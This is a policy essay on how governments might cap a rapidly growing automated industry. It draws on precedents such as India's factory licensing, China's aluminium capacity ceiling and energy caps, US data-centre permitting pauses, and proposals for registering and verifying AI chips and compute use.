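Industries stopped needing licences in different years, so Aghion and colleagues could compare those that no longer needed them with those that still did. They followed an average of 64 industries in each of 16 states from 1980 to 1997. Once an industry no longer needed licences, its number of factories rose by about 6%, so licensing had been keeping some firms out. Output rose by only about 3% on average, with a margin of error from a fall of 5% to a rise of 12%.

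The effect was small on average but varied widely between states. In industries freed from licensing, output rose in nine states and fell in seven, relative to industries that still needed licences. State labour law helps explain the difference. By 1997, output in Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, where the law favoured employers most, was about 10% higher than it would have been if labour law had not influenced the reform's effects. In West Bengal, where the law favoured workers most, it was 18% lower. India also cut tariffs and admitted more foreign investment in the 1990s, but the result held when Aghion and colleagues accounted for both. If a government lifted a cap on automated industry, production might likewise concentrate where the remaining rules were loosest.

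The comparison can't show how fast India would have grown without licensing, because it misses any harm that licensed and unlicensed industries shared. But the study's data show that licensing did not cap growth. Between 1980 and 1985, the last years before the first reform took hold, real output in the typical industry rose by about 50%, or more than 8% a year. Officials approved projects one at a time, and no rule limited the total they could approve.

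Licensing applied only to registered factories, meaning those with more than ten employees and electric power, or more than 20 employees without it. A fully automated plant with five employees would not have needed a licence. Many laws still use the number of employees to decide which firms to regulate, and automated industry could fall outside any of them in the same way.

### China's ceiling on aluminium

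China's limit on aluminium smelting is the closest precedent for capping a whole industry, and it took several attempts. SMM's *Special review for National Day* (2025), a history by a Chinese metals data company, says the central government first tried to curb excess capacity in 2003 but enforced the policy weakly. Output rose from 4.4 million tonnes in 2002 to 17.8 million in 2010. In 2013 the government proposed controlling total capacity, but capacity grew from about 30 million tonnes to almost 42 million by 2017.

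Enforcement became serious in April 2017, when four ministries ordered a clean-up of illegal projects. Reuters (2026) reports that by the end of the year the authorities had halted 5.37 million tonnes of "illegal" capacity and 6.19 million tonnes of "non-compliant" capacity. Fastmarkets' *2017 REVIEW* likewise puts the total at more than 11 million tonnes. SMM's history gives almost 32 million, which is surely a mistake because it would have been about three-quarters of the country's capacity.

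Those plants included five finished projects that the company Weiqiao closed just before they were due to start, as Dou (2017) reported in *Shandong Government Orders Metal Company to Shut Down Five Electrolytic Aluminum Projects*. Together they could have made 2.68 million tonnes a year. After seeing a provincial government shut down that much capacity, companies had good reason to take the ceiling seriously.

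The ceiling is usually given as 45 million tonnes a year, though SMM puts it at 45.5 million. A company that wants to build a smelter must now close an old one of at least the same capacity, or buy the right to replace one that another company is closing. For example, the producer Wanji plans to start a new smelter in December 2027 and demolish its old one the same month, according to Argus Media.

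Local officials check that the old plant has been dismantled. Chongqing, a city in south-west China, set out the steps in its 2022 rules on replacing industrial capacity. The seller must dismantle the pots in which the metal forms, as well as the transformers and rectifiers that supply their current. It then submits electricity bills, the demolition contract, and photographs taken before, during and after the work. Experts visit the site, and the city publishes the result for ten working days so that anyone can object. The new plant may not start production until the old equipment is gone.

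Companies pay for quotas, each of which gives the right to a tonne of yearly smelting capacity. This suggests that the ceiling restricts what they can build, since they would have no reason to buy quotas if they could add smelters freely.

| Sale | Yearly capacity | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Yankuang Keao, September 2017 | 140,000 tonnes | 10,014 yuan |
| Chalco to Yunnan Aluminium, after 2019 | 135,000 tonnes | about 4,000 yuan |
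| Yunnan Aluminium to Chalco's Qinghai branch, August 2023 | 100,000 tonnes | about 6,000 yuan |

The 2017 price comes from SMM's *Aluminum Capacity Swap Quota Prices Rise Sharply* (2017), and the two later prices are calculated from totals in AlCircle's *Chalco to sell 135,000tpa aluminium smelting capacity quota to Yunnan Aluminium* and Asian Metal's *Yunnan Aluminium transfers 100ktpa primary aluminum capacity quota to Chalco Qinghai Branch* (2023). Yunnan Aluminium and Chalco belong to the same state-owned group, so the later prices may differ from what unrelated companies would have paid. At the 2017 price, a company with no existing capacity would have had to spend about 5 billion yuan on quota for a 500,000-tonne smelter before buying any equipment.

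China's aluminium output grew by about 10% a year from 2013 to 2017, then by less than 3% a year through 2025. AlCircle's *Aluminium nears 46Mt, exceeds 45Mt cap* puts 2025 output at 45.02 million tonnes. Slower growth in the wider Chinese economy probably explains part of the slowdown.

Output has run above a yearly rate of 45 million tonnes since March 2026 without breaking the rule, because the ceiling applies to capacity. Smelters can get slightly more metal out of the same pots by running them better. The consultants AZ Global, quoted by Reuters, put the country's effective capacity at 45.26 million tonnes, less than 1% over the limit. A cap on robots would limit production much less tightly if a software update could double each machine's output.

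### The smelters that went abroad

Chinese companies that could no longer expand at home began to expand abroad. By 2023 they were planning at least 8 million tonnes of smelting capacity in other countries, equal to 18% of China's own, according to figures reported by S&P Global. Most of these projects were at an early stage. The Chinese projects in Indonesia, Angola, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan that AlCircle listed in 2026 add up to about 9 million tonnes, though some may never go ahead.

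Indonesia is the main destination because Chinese companies had already built industrial parks there for processing nickel, so they could put smelters next to existing power stations and ports. One of the new plants, Hua Chin, opened in 2025 with a capacity of 480,000 tonnes. The Russian trade journal Metallurgical Bulletin (2026) reported in late November that Indonesia had gone from two smelters to six within a year, and that another Chinese company was considering a seventh.

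The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air expects Indonesian smelting capacity to grow from 1 million tonnes in 2025 to 14 million in 2030, according to the newspaper Shangbao Indonesia (2026). Capacity would double about every 16 months, close to the pace Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, though human workers are building these smelters with ordinary equipment. A small industry can grow this fast when a large neighbour supplies the money and machinery, so a cap in one country can quickly shift growth to another.

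Whether this leakage counts as failure depends on what the ceiling was for. China wanted to relieve its power system and end a chaotic building boom, and smelters in Indonesia do not interfere with either aim. China's 2025 to 2027 plan for the aluminium industry keeps the ceiling and encourages companies to move from mining ore abroad to making metal there. Leakage does undermine a ceiling meant to limit carbon emissions, because they do the same damage wherever they occur. Many of the Indonesian projects rely on their own coal-fired power stations, and Associated Press' *Indonesia doubles down on coal to power its aluminum expansion* (2026) reports that the expansion conflicts with efforts to cut emissions.

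The same distinction would apply to a cap on automated industry. Factories abroad might be tolerable if the cap were meant to protect local workers or the local grid. But if it were meant to keep humans able to supervise dangerous production, moving a factory to a country with fewer inspectors would make the problem worse.

Old equipment can be moved elsewhere too. Reuters reports that a Chinese consortium built the first phase of an Angolan smelter with equipment from China, probably from a plant that closed to make way for a new one. Chongqing's inspection form covers where dismantled equipment went, and a robot regulator would need to track this as well, especially since robots are much easier to ship than smelters.

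### What made a cap hold

The limits on Wells Fargo and on Chinese aluminium both applied to things officials could easily define and measure. The bank already recorded its assets in its accounts. A smelter is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. At 13,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, the maximum China now sets for new replacement projects, a plant making 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 740 megawatts continuously. Indian officials, by contrast, had to judge applications from factories making almost everything, with no single total to check them against. Automated industry would be more like India's case, because it would involve many products and kinds of machine.

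Both caps also limited a level, which is simpler than limiting a rate of growth. Under China's swap rule, an inspector can compare one new smelter with one old smelter without knowing the national total. Under Plan A's fourfold ceiling, most robots could be additions that replace no old machine, so inspectors would have to check each one against a register of new permits. A freeze would be easier to enforce, but it would give up all the growth that Plan A is meant to keep.

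The companies under each cap could also tolerate it. Wells Fargo remained a huge and profitable bank. Chinese smelters have done well because the ceiling keeps new competitors out, and Reuters describes their margins as strong. Owners of old plants can even make money by closing them. Chalco gained 800 million yuan in 2019 when it shut a subsidiary and sold 170,000 tonnes of quota. Companies that profit from a cap have a reason to report anyone who breaks it. Plan A would auction its permits, so most of that profit would go to the public and existing firms would have less reason to defend the rule.

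### How long enforcement took

These precedents differ most from automated industry in speed. Officials had years to notice a problem, try a rule, find that it didn't work and try again. The table shows how much an industry that doubled its output every year would grow during some of the delays above.

| Step | Time | Growth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a smelter in Chongqing has gone | up to 9 weeks | 13% |
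| Reaching the deadline for Wells Fargo's first outside review | 8 months | 58% |
| Repairing Wells Fargo until the Fed lifted the cap | 7 years and 4 months | about 160-fold |
| Getting from China's first curbs to a ceiling that held | 14 years | about 16,000-fold |

China's aluminium output grew about eightfold between 2002 and 2017, which is three doublings. The government had time to fail twice at capping the industry because this growth took 15 years. An industry that doubled every year would grow as much in three years.

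A growth cap like Wells Fargo's would also be much harsher at that speed. If a bank's rivals grow by 5% a year, a bank that cannot grow for seven years and four months ends up about 30% smaller relative to them. An automated firm frozen for as long while its rivals doubled every year would end up at less than 1% of its original size relative to them. Its owners would fight the order in court, move the business or hide its growth, because they would lose almost everything by obeying.

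Even the Fed's careful averaging would work less well for a firm that doubles in size every year. Such a firm could meet the limit on average over six months and still end the period about 18% above it. Regulators could use daily readings from electricity meters instead of quarterly accounts.

Some of the delays were avoidable. China's ministries issued their order in April 2017 and had halted more than 11 million tonnes of capacity by December, so a determined government can act within months. The timing of checks also matters. An Indian company couldn't build until it had a licence, and a new Chinese smelter can't start until the one it replaces has closed. Under rules like these, a firm has to wait if officials are slow, whereas a firm that is checked only after it expands can keep growing in the meantime. Prior approval is therefore safer for a fast-growing industry, but an automated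 firm would lose far more from each week of waiting than an Indian manufacturer did, so officials would be under more pressure to approve applications without reading them.

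## Limits on electricity

Before it can open, a large factory or data centre needs a grid connection, usually a new substation, and often environmental and local permits. Electricity supply therefore already involves the kind of prior approval that would suit a fast-growing industry. Several American states have begun using those approvals to slow or screen new data centres. They mostly want to protect household bills, water supplies and the grid, but their rules give some idea of how a limit on automated industry might work.

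### Why power is easy to police

A site that draws 50 megawatts (MW) uses about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes. Its meter records that use continuously, and its power lines and transformers are hard to hide. Electricity is also the slowest essential sector to expand in Binder's model, so a legal limit would tighten an existing constraint.

However, a meter reading doesn't show what the electricity is used for. Fifty megawatts could run 100,000 robots at 500 watts each, or 50,000 H100 chips at 1 kilowatt each, including cooling. It would meet only about a fifteenth of a large aluminium smelter's demand.

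A tax on electricity would do little to slow the use of robots. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a robot's electricity costs 5 cents an hour, while the worker it replaces in Binder's example costs $30 an hour. If the tax made electricity 20 times as expensive, the robot's power would still cost only $1 an hour. Households and smelters would suffer long before robot owners did, so a government would have to limit the amount of power instead.

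### How much power Plan A would need

Plan A would allow the United States 80 million robots in 2032. At 0.5 kilowatts each, they would draw 40 gigawatts (GW), adding about 8% to the roughly 480 GW the country now uses on average. If Plan A's 5 billion H100-equivalents were all actual H100s, at 1 kilowatt each, they would draw 5,000 GW, about ten times what the country now uses.

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the figure would be lower. If efficiency improved by 40% a year from 2023, chips in 2032 would do about 20 times as much computing per watt, and 5 billion H100-equivalents would need roughly 250 GW. That is still half of current US electricity consumption and six times what the robots would use.

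A cap on total electricity use would also restrict factories. If the government let national consumption grow by 5% a year, the first year's increase would be 24 GW, enough to power 48 million robots. But the mines and factories where those robots worked would need electricity too. American industry uses about a quarter of the country's electricity, or 120 GW. If industrial output were doubling every year with today's methods, industry would use up the 24 GW in about three months. Firms could then burn gas or coal directly for heat, so an effective cap would have to cover fuel too.

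### The queue in Texas

Companies have asked to connect about 474 GW of new demand to the Texas grid, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects*. That is more than five times the grid's record peak, and data centres account for about 90% of the requested demand. Much of this demand will probably never appear, because a developer can request connections in several places and build in only one.

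Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires anyone seeking more than 75 MW at a single site to disclose other requests in Texas that could lead them to change or withdraw this one, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. Applicants must also pay $100,000 for a connection study and disclose whether they control the site, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. These rules apply to large users in general, so they would also cover a big robot factory.

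On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), no project could move forward until the audit was complete, and regulators would refuse to connect any that failed to comply. DLA Piper (2026) reported that the grid operator, ERCOT, postponed its first study of a batch of requests. But the state's utility commission has let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

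Holland & Knight (2026) reported that regulators told a legislative committee on 19 August that they had no explicit authority over the audit's "community impact" questions and would rely on voluntary statements from developers. Regulators also recommended a law requiring data centres to register, so that the state would have accurate information about their water and electricity use (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*). Texas would need that information to enforce a limit on either.

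A queue delays projects without limiting how many can eventually connect. Texas could turn its batch studies into a cap by deciding in advance how much demand each batch may add. Officials could then choose among the applicants instead of connecting them in the order they applied. A utility can also stop connections altogether. AEP Ohio did this for new data centres until July 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that supports such pauses.

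### Pauses in New York and Maine

New York introduced the first statewide pause on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order halts certain environmental permits for new or expanded data centres of 50 MW or more. It has no fixed end date, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes, although Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) describes a delay of up to one year. The pause lasts until the state completes a study of how data centres affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year.

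The order applies only to discretionary permits from the state's environmental department, and only if the department had not declared the application complete by 14 July. Projects that need only local approval can proceed. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) also lists exemptions for facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A data centre that directed a robot factory might therefore be exempt, which would defeat the purpose of a limit on automated industry.

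New York's main concern is who pays for the grid. By May 2026 its connection queue contained nearly 12 GW of requests from data centres, more than 8 GW of which had arrived in 2025. Hochul's order justifies the pause partly as a way to protect ordinary customers from the cost of upgrades. State officials must hold a technical conference by 31 December 2026 and publish proposals for connecting large users by 12 February 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, 2026). If data centres end up paying for their own upgrades, that will solve much of the state's problem and construction could resume at full speed. Hochul has since announced further rules on transparency, safety and incident reporting (Hallum, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*, 2026).

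The state's legislators want stricter rules. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would stop the environmental department for a year from issuing new permits to data centres of 20 MW or more, except those already under construction. Utilities would have to charge large data centres the full cost of serving them. From 2030, data centres of 5 MW or more would need to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources, rising to 90% from 2040.

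New York's legislature passed a data center moratorium bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). The bill had still not reached Governor Hochul on 2 December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

The bill's ban on permits would end after 12 months, but the environmental report meant to guide future rules could take 18. Utilities would have until June 2030 to put the new rates fully into effect. An industry that doubled every year from now would be about 11 times as large by then.

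The choice between a 20 MW and a 50 MW threshold may matter less than these delays. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 large data centres in the queue, with a combined demand of 9,682 MW. They average almost 350 MW each, far above either threshold.

Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project at a former mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Maine instead ended tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The statewide limit failed over one local project, and a cap on automated industry would threaten many more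 such projects.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Unlike the state measures, the federal bill is partly about the dangers of AI itself. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, describes it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill's findings cite warnings about human extinction, lost jobs and machines that outsmart people.

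The U.S. Senate bill would ban building AI data centres and upgrading existing ones. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. This second test is useful because an inspector could check it without knowing what the computers were doing.

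The ban would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Under those laws, the federal government would have to approve AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the gains from AI and robotics. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and affected communities could reject them. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check compliance. The conditions might matter little, because a later Congress could repeal the ban without meeting any of them.

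The Associated Press judged Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill unlikely to advance in either chamber when Sanders introduced it (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS News, 2026). Some Democrats fear that a pause would give China the lead in AI (Long and Webb, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*, 2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main size test | What it restricts |
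|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | In force | Over 75 MW at one site | Connection without disclosure and a study fee |
| New York executive order | In force | 50 MW or more | Some state environmental permits |
| New York bill | Awaiting the governor | 20 MW or more | New state environmental permits, for one year |
| Maine bill | Vetoed | Over 20 MW | New data centres, for 18 months |
| Federal bill | Introduced | Over 20 MW with dense or liquid-cooled servers, or any site running AI at scale | Construction and upgrades |

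### What a pause achieves

At least 100 localities have approved their own pauses on data centres, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Brookings, an American think tank, argues that these measures may temporarily quiet local opposition but will not slow projects already under way or reduce demand for computing. It wants governments to use the pauses to gather data and set rules. It notes that estimates of data centres' effects vary greatly because companies do not disclose the necessary figures.

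The criticism is persuasive for a ban by a town or a single state, since developers can build elsewhere. A national ban would be harder to avoid, but it too would only postpone growth unless officials used the time well. If automated industry were doubling every year, a one-year pause would delay growth by one doubling. The pause would help most if regulators began with a list of what they needed to learn and a rule ready to test.

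Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticises the federal bill for trying to make AI safer by restricting buildings, which would in turn restrict computing. That route is indirect, and limits on the chips themselves would be more precise, but governments already know how to find and inspect buildings and substations.

### China's limits on energy

China has the most experience with a cap on a whole economy's energy use. For 2006 to 2010, its government aimed to cut energy use per unit of GDP by about 20%, and made local officials responsible for part of the cut. As the deadline approached in late 2010, some officials cut power to factories and even homes. Many factories kept working with diesel generators, which contributed to a national diesel shortage. China officially achieved a cut of 19.1%, but switching factories to diesel had reduced only their use of grid electricity, not their total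 energy use.

In 2016 the government added a national ceiling on total energy use, creating the combination known as "dual control". The ceiling for 2020 was equivalent to 5 billion tonnes of standard coal, which allowed growth of about 3% a year from 2015. Use came to 4.98 billion tonnes, though the pandemic had slowed the economy that year. The ceiling covered fuel as well as electricity, so a factory could not avoid it by burning coal on site.

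In August 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, gave nine provinces its most serious warning because their energy intensity had risen in the first half of the year. Officials in some provinces responded with sudden cuts. Yunnan ordered producers of industrial silicon and yellow phosphorus to reduce output by 90% from September to December. By late September, power rationing had spread to about 20 provinces.

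Dual control was only partly to blame. Coal was scarce and expensive, and because the government limited electricity prices, many power stations lost money on each unit they sold. The coal shortage was the main cause in the north-east, where homes lost power. The central government then told mines to produce more and let electricity prices rise further.

The episode shows a weakness of annual and five-year targets, since provinces could let factories expand for months and then cut back sharply before the deadline. Automated industry would gain more from such a delay, because plants built in the early months could already be making equipment for more plants. Monthly limits, enforced with meter readings, would leave less time for this.

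Another weakness of intensity targets is that officials can meet them by overstating GDP. Inner Mongolia admitted in 2018 that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 didn't exist. Energy targets may not have been the motive, but the false figures made its industry look more efficient than it was.

China is now replacing its energy limits with carbon limits. In December 2021 its leaders decided that new renewable energy, and fuel used as a raw material, would no longer count towards the limit on total energy use. Under a plan the government published in 2024, the main target for 2026 to 2030 is carbon emissions per unit of GDP. A limit on total emissions becomes the main target once they have peaked.

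It makes sense for climate policy to limit carbon emissions rather than total energy use, because a cap on all energy holds back clean industry along with dirty industry. A government trying to slow an industrial explosion would need to hold back both, but a carbon limit would not restrict how often a solar-powered robot factory could double in size.

### More work from the same power

A power cap, like a cap on computing, would restrict AI less as AI became more efficient. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

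The price of computing can fall without any drop in energy use. A chip that rents for $2 an hour might use 10 cents' worth of electricity, so a lower price may only mean that chips got cheaper or companies accepted lower profits. Smaller models and better software, however, reduce both costs and energy use.

The amount of AI work that a fixed power supply can do will probably grow at a rate between two simple cases. If the energy needed for each task fell as fast as Epoch AI estimates cost is falling, the same supply could do 13 times as much work after one year and 169 times as much after two. Regulators would then have to cut the power cap by 92% every year to hold the amount of work steady. If only the chips improved, by 40% a year, the work would double about every two years, and the yearly cut would be 29%.

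A power cap would restrain heavy industry more firmly. The chemistry of making aluminium requires at least 6,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, a little under half of what China allows new replacement smelters to use. Even a perfectly efficient smelter could therefore make only about twice as much metal with the same power as one that just meets China's limit.

New York's pause covers construction and expansion, so the owner of an existing data centre could probably install better chips and do far more computing without a new permit. The federal bill's ban on upgrades would prevent this, but only if inspectors could tell an upgrade from a repair.

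### Private power and split sites

A firm that generates its own electricity can do without the grid. Some American data centres already run their own gas-fired plants, as Inside Climate News reports in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Brookings notes that Memphis residents feared turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI would worsen air pollution, and that the civil rights group NAACP sued.

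Measures that protect household bills can make private power more common. In March 2026, technology companies signed pledges at the White House to buy, bring or build their own power supply, according to Long and Webb. The New York bill would require data centres of 5 MW or more to generate as much renewable energy on site as feasible. Both measures would ease pressure on other customers, but refusing a grid connection does less to limit a data centre that has its own power plant.

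In Texas, a large electricity user needs the utility commission's approval to pair with an existing power station, under a rule published by the Texas Secretary of State. The rule does not apply to a firm that builds a new power station for itself. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to decide. Lawyers for Crusoe, the company behind a huge data centre in Abilene, objected to a 180-day delay, as Inside Climate News reported in *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

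Still, private power stations are hard to hide. A gas plant needs turbines and a steady supply of fuel. A solar farm that supplied 50 MW day and night would need batteries and about 200 MW of panels, covering roughly five square kilometres. A government could close most of this gap by licensing every generator above a certain size, on or off the grid.

Splitting a project into smaller sites would be harder to stop. A developer who wanted 350 MW could build eight sites of 44 MW each and stay below the 50 MW threshold in the New York bill, which counts facilities together only if they are at the same site and under common control. The federal bill also counts neighbouring or connected sites together, but two sites a few kilometres apart might still count separately under its 20 MW test. Its other test, for sites that run AI at scale, might apply to them.

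Splitting power use across several sites is inconvenient for training a large AI model, which works best when many chips sit close together. It is much less of a problem for running robots, because each factory can have its own small data centre. A limit on automated industry would therefore need to apply to the total power that a company and its subsidiaries use across all their sites.

### Moving the demand elsewhere

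Local limits can move construction rather than stop it. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that a data centre project moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. People in Memphis could still face higher bills, because a new data centre can raise prices for everyone its utility serves, including customers in other states.

Bitcoin mining, in which companies run large numbers of specialised computers to earn digital currency, shows how this can happen between countries. In 2021 Inner Mongolia shut down its miners to help meet its energy targets, and the central government soon extended the crackdown nationwide. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin computing fell from 44% in May to zero in July, while the American share grew. By September China's share had recovered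 to 22%, apparently because many miners were working in secret. A robot factory would be harder to hide, since mining computers are small and need no deliveries of steel or parts.

A data centre in orbit would not need a grid connection, so electricity regulators would have no say over it, though its operator would still need a government's permission for every launch. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip. A 50 MW orbital data centre would need about 180,000 square metres of solar panels, plus radiators to shed heat.

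## Limits on AI chips and their use

A limit on chips can apply to AI alone, while a limit on electricity applies to everything a site does with its power. Officials can start enforcing a chip limit at the few factories that make the chips. How much such a limit would slow automated industry depends on what people use the chips for, because training a new AI model takes thousands of times as many chips as running a copy of it.

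### Why governments can count chips

Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design AI chips. Astral Codex Ten lists TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few that can manufacture them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that a handful of suppliers provide the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and the machines that print their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Inspectors at the chip factories could record almost every new AI chip before it left. A regulator of robots, by contrast, would have to monitor the makers of robot arms, drones, cranes and excavators all over the world.

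AI chips are also expensive. An H100 costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A company that wanted 100,000 of them would have to spend $4 billion on the chips, construct a building and secure enough electricity. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance.

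Regulators can measure capacity or work done. Capacity is the computing power a customer has at a given moment, which a cap on H100-equivalents would limit. Work done is the number of calculations a customer has run over a period, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats it as the relevant measure for limits on training. A law would probably need both measures, because a company could train a very large model slowly on a permitted number of chips.

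### From the factory to the data centre

Plan A would regulate chips at every step. Chip factories and the companies that buy chips would register with the government and admit inspectors, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres would also register, and would have to show they could resist cyberattacks. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, and guesses that it would raise chip prices by a few per cent. The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year anyway. The comparison works for the paperwork, but chip regulators would also have to deal with governments that help companies hide chips.

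The United States already applies similar checks to some exports. In January 2026 the Trump administration set conditions for selling certain AI chips to China. As Astral Codex Ten summarises them, a chipmaker must verify who its customers are and prove that those customers verify their own customers. It must certify how well users protect the chips from theft, and an outside laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported. Customers must also promise to inform the US government before disclosing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any AI they train on the chips.

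The Commerce Department's January rule also limited quantity. For each type of chip, the total computing power shipped to China could not exceed half of what American customers received. This cap rises with American sales, so if those sales doubled every year, permitted exports could double too. The rule protects an American lead without slowing growth, and it does not create a register of the chips inside the United States.

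Smuggling weakens export rules and could prevent a later agreement. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that if smugglers bring chips into China, even the Chinese government may not know where they are. The government could then sincerely want a deal and still be unable to prove that it had no secret project. Kokotajlo favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

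Barnett suggests keeping a register accurate after the first sale by limiting how many chips small buyers can buy directly and letting them rent computing from large data centres instead. The chips would stay in a few places, but many people could use them. Renting would suit factory owners less well than AI companies, because a factory could have to stop production whenever its internet connection failed.

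A chip could also report its own location. A trusted server sends it a coded message, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but only a copied key can make it seem nearer. Barnett would therefore require tamper-resistant mechanisms on the next generation of chips, and would have the chips stop working if they could not prove their location. As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location checks on controlled AI chips before export. Inspectors would still have to check older chips in person.

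### The chips nobody declares

The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find nearly all AI chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report its estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. According to Astral Codex Ten, investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips using the size and power demand of big sites and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. Nobody has tested either figure with an actual search.

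If a country had 10 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would amount to 150,000 chips. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000, so the hidden chips could train one. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this kind would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. That may be reassuring about superintelligence, but it is less so about industry, because on Binder's central assumption that each chip does the work of 16 people, 150,000 hidden chips could do the work of 2.4 million.

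Ordinary phones and computers also contain a lot of computing power. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world, and no government could recruit that many in secret. Small chips also work together badly over long distances. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run across scattered sites has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised AI chips.

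This margin of safety depends on slow growth in consumer electronics. Plan A would introduce permits for consumer chips, or redesign the chips so they could not train AI, if production were heading for about twice today's level. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Automated electronics factories that doubled their output every year would reach it in one year, possibly before the new design was ready.

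### Inspecting what the chips do

Once officials know where the chips are, they still have to know what the chips are calculating. For rented computing, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes audits of each cloud customer, with a simple formula:

calculations = peak speed per chip × share of that speed used × seconds running × number of chips

An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second. If a customer runs 1,000 of them at 40% of that speed for 30 days, the total is about 10^24 calculations. To reach 10^27, a plausible legal limit for one training run, the customer would need 100,000 chips for more than nine months. But if the customer split the job evenly between ten providers, each would see only a tenth of the total. The providers would therefore have to share their records, as banks do to detect fraud.

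When a company owns its chips, there is no outside cloud provider to audit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The inspector's equipment converts all the traffic into short codes, called hashes, and records the time of each. If the inspector later asks about a certain hour, the company must show that the jobs it declared account for the traffic. It can't alter the data undetected, because the altered data would produce different hashes. Someone could still carry results out on a disk, so the site would also need guards. The method does not cover undeclared data centres.

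Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that countries could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing special monitoring hardware. Kokotajlo points out that inspectors could already do a crude version of this by visiting every data centre and touching the chips to confirm that they were cold and switched off, though the chips would do no work in the meantime. He thinks that with a crash programme, countries could have transparent new data centres running in six to 18 months.

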